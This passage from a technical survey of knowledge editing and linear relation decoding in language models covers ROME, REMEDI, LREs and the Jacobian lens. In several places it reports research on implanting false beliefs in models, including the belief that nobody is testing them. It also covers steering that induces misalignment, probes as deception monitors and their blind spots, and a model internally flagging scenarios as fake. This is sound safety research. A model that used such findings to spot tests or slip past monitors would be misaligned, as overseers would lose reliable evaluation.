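Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The edited matrix Ŵ satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* while changing the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. These edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation.

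Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the argument fact by fact. It predicts that if tracing places a fact at layer 6, editing layer 6 should work especially well for that fact. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the correlation between tracing results and editing success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

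Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They distinguish where a representation carries a fact from where best to change it, but don't conclude that tracing is useless. They also caution that their results concern short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J. Still, with REMEDI too, a developer can change a model's answer without knowing how the model produced the old one.

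A different approach is to follow a fact through the model as it is recalled. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 and GPT-J, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps:

1. Early MLPs fill the vector of the subject's last token with many attributes. Cancelling these updates in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words that could be read from the vector by about 88%. Cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
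2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention at that last token extracts the requested attribute from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's cases, the top word in at least one attention update was the model's eventual answer.

Geva and colleagues' account fits REMEDI well, because REMEDI edits the token that later layers read from. It may also explain which layers work best to edit. On COUNTERFACT, the best results came from editing layer 1, before the MLPs have added much information about a famous subject. For unknown people such as Anita, there is little information to override, and editing early or middle layers worked about equally well. The account may also explain Euler's birthplace. After an early edit towards opera, later MLPs may add to the vector facts that usually accompany opera. This is a conjecture, but intervening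 on those MLPs could test it.

### Whether edits hold in realistic use

Model-editing scores looked much better in 2022 and 2023 than they do now. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them as ordinary question-answering systems. Across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, against about 96% in earlier reports. Much of the difference came from the earlier tests' use of teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds in the correct answer word by word, so that one mistake can't lead to another. Those tests also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point.

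Success rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success fell to about 10%. They did not test REMEDI. REMEDI has the advantage that its edits can't accumulate in the weights, but its efficacy score of 98.2 only means that the new answer became more likely than the old one, not that GPT-J would write it.

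Newer tests have found further weaknesses in weight editing:

- Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, show that the ranking of methods changes with the metric and with the number of facts edited at once.
- Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScEdit*, found that every method did worse when the task was to explain how to do something that depends on the new fact.
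- *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) pairs edits with negated questions, for which a model that had learned the fact should not produce the inserted answer. Often it still did, which suggests that the edit had promoted a word rather than changed a belief.
- *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports a large drop on facts that follow from the edited one.

The last result is nearly the reverse of the Euler problem. Weight edits often fail to produce the consequences that follow from an edit, whereas REMEDI gave Euler a birthplace that did not follow from the edit.

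Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by checking whether it uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. AlphaEdit, a recent weight-editing method, did poorly throughout. Prompting made the model use the claims, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if the claim were true produced the most durable beliefs, but they were still fragile for claims as absurd as an inverse cube law of gravity.

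Synthetic documents require a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training only once, much as REMEDI does. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag, then put unseen facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. The resulting beliefs held up less well when challenged than those from training on each fact separately.

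Sutradhar and Roger also have a different purpose from Hernandez's. They want to give a model false beliefs during safety tests, for example that nobody is testing it, and see how it behaves. In first trials, the tag did not clearly do better than ordinary instructions. They mention REMEDI but don't test it, and they wrongly class it with methods that overwrite weights without training. REMEDI leaves the model's weights unchanged and does require training.

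Among current methods, REMEDI most resembles steering vectors, which researchers also add to a model's activations while it runs, usually to change a general behaviour rather than one fact. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors work only when the model represents the behaviour as a consistent direction. Vectors calculated from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples also varied widely. REMEDI's 5,000 training examples may protect it from that variation, but it still depends on adding a vector being the right way to express a fact.

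Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task and averaged the difference. Adding the resulting vector to a model could produce harmful behaviour in areas unrelated to that task. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether REMEDI's edits damaged fluency, the edited entity or its neighbours, but not whether they changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

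## Reading facts out of a language model with a linear function

REMEDI writes a fact into the representation of a subject. Hernandez also worked on reading facts out, in a project he led jointly with Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern University. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the", the vector for "Davis" passes through many layers of attention and MLPs before the model outputs "trumpet". In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues found that for some relations, one matrix and one offset can approximate what all those layers compute.

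The same matrix should map each musician to their instrument, such as Cat Stevens to the guitar and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations this way in 2001 and called it linear relational embedding (LRE). They set out to learn such matrices, whereas Hernandez and Sharma's team looked for them in language models that hadn't been trained to represent relations this way.

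### From a derivative to a linear function

Let s be the model's vector for the last token of the subject at some middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model reads off its next word. For a prompt c that expresses the relation, everything in between is a function, o = F(s, c). This function is very complicated, but close to any one subject s₀ a first-order approximation should be accurate:

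F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes as one number in s changes.

Nothing guarantees that a matrix calculated at Miles Davis will work for Carol Jantsch, whose vector may be far away. Hernandez and colleagues therefore calculated W and b at eight subjects, each time with the other seven facts in the prompt as examples, and averaged the results. They then multiplied W by a constant, β:

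LRE(s) = βWs + b

They needed β because W underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another. In four relations they measured, the real change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times the predicted change. They attribute this to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size, so that a change in the length of s doesn't carry through to o. For GPT-J they set β to 2.25 for every relation, which raised the average match with the full model from 43% to 59%.

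Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a more intuitive explanation. They use a version of the formula in which β also rescales part of the offset, and rearrange it as

mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the example subjects and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at each. The first term, which they call the anchor, is the same for every subject. Without β it dominates, and the function returns much the same object whoever the subject is.

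### Two tests, and an edit in two dimensions

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top prediction matches the full model's. Causality tests whether the LRE also describes what happens when someone changes the subject's vector. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues take the output vector o′ that the model produces for a guitarist and solve for the shift in s that should lead there:

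Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the vector for "Davis" and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, and let b = (0, 1) and β = 1. The two output coordinates are the scores for "trumpet" and "guitar", in that order. The vector for Miles Davis, (2, 1), maps to (4, 2), so "trumpet" scores higher. The vector for Cat Stevens, (0, 3), maps to (0, 4), so "guitar" scores higher. Subtracting the first output from the second gives (−4, 2). Applying W⁻¹ halves the first coordinate and gives Δs = (−2, 2). Adding this to (2, 1) gives (0, 3), the vector for Cat Stevens.

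The plain inverse fails with real matrices. Inverting W means dividing by its singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and many of these are close to zero. If the second factor in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, an error of 0.1 in the output would become a shift of 10 in the subject. The team therefore inverted W only along the directions with the largest singular values, using between 17 and 243 directions depending on the relation.

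### What 47 relations showed

The team assembled 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Most were factual, and the rest covered common sense, word forms and stereotypes such as the assumed gender of a doctor. They tested each model only on facts that it already got right. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
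| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was just below 60% for the paper's running example, musicians and their instruments. For company CEOs, none of the linear methods tested scored above 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of the CEOs when prompted.

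The 2024 MIT News article *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* misread this result when it said that the functions "retrieved the correct information more than 60 percent of the time". Sixty percent was a threshold that just under half of the relations passed, not the overall success rate. The average was close to that, at 59%, but it is not very informative because results ranged from 6% to 98%. Hernandez was more careful in the same article, saying that "not everything is linearly encoded" and that for some facts the model seems to be "doing something more intricate".

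The LREs were more faithful than three simpler alternatives: adding a fixed vector to s, decoding s directly into words, and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. The regression has to estimate millions of matrix entries from only eight pairs of vectors, whereas each Jacobian supplies a full matrix of derivatives from a single example. The comparison with regression is therefore better evidence of how efficiently the method uses examples than of whether a better linear function exists.

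Faithfulness and causality correlated at 0.84 across relations, which Hernandez and colleagues present as evidence that a causally effective LRE also describes the model's computation. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they chose β to make the two measures agree as well as possible, and chose the layer and the rank of the inverse for the best causality. When they chose the layer and rank for the best faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. Causality was also higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. For example, edits changed the CEO to the intended one 31% of the time, even though the function used to make them predicted the right CEO only 6% of the time. An edit evidently needs only a roughly correct direction to succeed, so its success is weak evidence that the function matches the model's computation.

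Faithfulness also depends on the choice of layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, it was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then collapsed. The team suspected that late layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. To test this, they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport was the next word after the athlete's name. Faithfulness then kept rising in the late layers, consistent with their hypothesis.

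### The attribute lens

An LRE can be applied to any hidden representation, not only the one it was fitted on. The team called this use the attribute lens. It passes a representation through the LRE for a chosen relation and decodes the result into words. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives "basketball" and the lens for universities gives "Princeton". Both are correct for Bradley, who is also a former senator, whichever of his roles the model mentions next.

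They then tested the lens on facts that GPT-J normally gets right, using prompts designed to make it get them wrong. There were 11,891 prompts of each of two kinds. One kind stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. The table shows how often the true answer ranked first or in the top three.

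| | True answer first | In the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Output, after repetition | 2% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, after repetition | 54% | 71% |
| Output, after instruction | 3% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, after instruction | 63% | 78% |

This supports the idea that internal states can reveal errors that don't show in the output. Even though GPT-J was about to produce "Oslo", the lens could still recover "London" from its vector for "England". But some of that information was visible without the lens, since the true answer was among the model's three most likely next words in 41% and 25% of cases.

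The result is much weaker evidence about detecting deception, because the lens can show that a fact is available but not why the model said something else. The prompt supplied the falsehood, and GPT-J was continuing a pattern or following an instruction, with no sign that it aimed to mislead anyone. If Geva and colleagues are right that early MLPs fill in a subject's usual attributes, "London" would probably also show up at "England" in a novel where the capital is Oslo, or in an accurate report of somebody's mistake.

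The experimenters also knew which relation to check and had eight examples of it. Those conditions may be realistic for capital cities, but if a model conceals what it is trying to do, the concealed information is unlikely to be the object of a catalogued relation.

The test contained only prompts designed to produce errors, so it did not measure false alarms. LREs give a different answer for 41% of the facts that GPT-J gets right, averaged over relations. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would raise many false alarms, though far fewer for capitals than for CEOs. MIT News reports that a model which answers incorrectly "has often stored the correct information". The experiment supports this for deliberately induced errors about facts the model was known to have, but it doesn't show how often this is true of a model's ordinary mistakes.

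### First tokens and easy facts

All of these scores treat an answer as correct if its first token is correct, which Hernandez and colleagues list as a limitation. This causes no problem for 26 of the 47 relations, because every object starts with a different token. It does matter for universities, because many of their names begin with "University of". When Rohweder and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE could match the model on all 54 without containing any information about where they studied.

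Two relations about the years in which US presidents were born or elected initially had perfect faithfulness because the model and the LRE were both producing a space before the number. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

The restriction to facts that the model gets right is a more serious objection for anyone interested in errors, since the main results then describe only how a model reaches correct answers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) later fitted LREs without requiring the model to know the eight example facts, and these LREs worked just as well. This makes the restriction less worrying, because the linear structure doesn't seem to depend on the model having learned the examples.

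### Why some relations are linear and others are not

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results have names of people or companies as answers, and guessed that these sets of answers are too large to encode linearly at one layer. Merullo and colleagues instead counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, the average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. Causality was reliably above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached that count early or late in training.

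Stars and their constellations are an exception. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average. The model must be recalling these facts in some way that a single LRE doesn't capture. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether frequent facts are more linear or whether current methods just find their linear structure more easily.

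The frequency effect also looks weaker in newer data. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, and 0.57 between the frequency of the object alone and faithfulness. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different quality measures, kinds of correlation and ways of counting.

Another possibility is that linearity is an accident of how one particular model arranges its numbers. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove that under certain conditions it isn't. Suppose two models assign identical probabilities to every next token. In the simplest case, their final-layer vectors are then related by an invertible matrix M, so that f(x) = M f̃(x) for every text x. If the first model represents a relation q linearly, with f(s, q) = A f(s) + a for every subject s, then substituting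 gives

f̃(s, q) = M⁻¹AM f̃(s) + M⁻¹a

which is linear as well. The property therefore holds in all models with those probabilities or in none of them. The theorem doesn't say which relations are linear. It also concerns only final-layer vectors and exactly equal probabilities, whereas LREs start from middle layers and no two separately trained models agree exactly.

Failing to find an LRE doesn't prove that a relation is non-linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's own answers to questions about a sentence, such as what language it is in, what tense it uses or whether it is true. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reproduced the answers about language with an F1 score of 0.98, while the LRE method failed. LREs did about as well as the probe only for truthfulness. Results also varied with the model,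 the layer and, for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the wording of the question.

This weakens the claim in the abstract of the 2023 paper that some knowledge "is not linearly encoded". But Valer and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of sentences to choose among at most 20 answers. Like other probes, it can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Nobody has used this method to show that a company's CEO is linearly encoded.

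In October 2026 Rohweder and colleagues published another explanation. They predicted how faithful an LRE would be without using its relation. For each type of subject, such as countries, they averaged Jacobians over a few examples in the neutral prompt "… is known for". They used the result, the entity lens, to rank possible outputs for each subject, and checked how high the answer to a given question ranked. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. On their account, a relation looks linear when its answer is one of the things the model already associates with the subject, as Paris is for France but a CEO rarely is for a company.

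In one experiment, they took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The LRE for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. They then replaced its matrix, the part that depends on the subject, with the matrix from the LRE for largest cities and kept the original offset. The result was still correct for 12 countries, while the offset alone was correct for none. So the information about which relation is being asked for is mostly in the offset, and the matrices are more interchangeable than the idea of one function per relation suggests. The reverse swap worked less well, reducing the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

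The correlation was weaker than 0.74 in other models, at 0.50 to 0.69 in five of them and only 0.43 in GPT-J, the model behind most of the original results. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector directly into words predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did (0.79 against 0.66), and adding a line break before the prompt raised the entity lens's correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. The method also fails in extreme cases. For example, an LRE for the gender of a name can be faithful because there are only two possible answers, even though no name is "known for" its gender. Still, the explanation fits well with the one based on frequency, since a city that constantly appears beside a country's name is likely to become one of the country's most prominent associations.

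### The Jacobian lens

The entity lens is a variant of a tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They name the LRE work as a related technique, and the mathematics is nearly the same. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer vector at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a hidden representation by J_ℓ and decoding the result gives a ranked list of words that the representation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

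An LRE averages over eight prompts about one relation and uses one output position, so it reads out one fact about one subject. The Jacobian lens instead averages over a thousand varied prompts and all later positions, has no offset, and needs only one matrix per layer. It doesn't require a relation to be specified beforehand, which removes one of the main obstacles to using the attribute lens for monitoring.

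Gurnee and colleagues tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" with "China" in the same way made the model give China's capital, language and continent in the corresponding prompts. In a wider set of swaps, including months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when the model's output did not mention that the scenario might be a test.

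The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has a version of the first-token problem. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some tasks, including one-step factual recall, hardly depend on the representations the lens picks out. LREs were built to describe that kind of recall, so although they are older and narrower, they may still be the better tool for a question like which instrument Miles Davis played.
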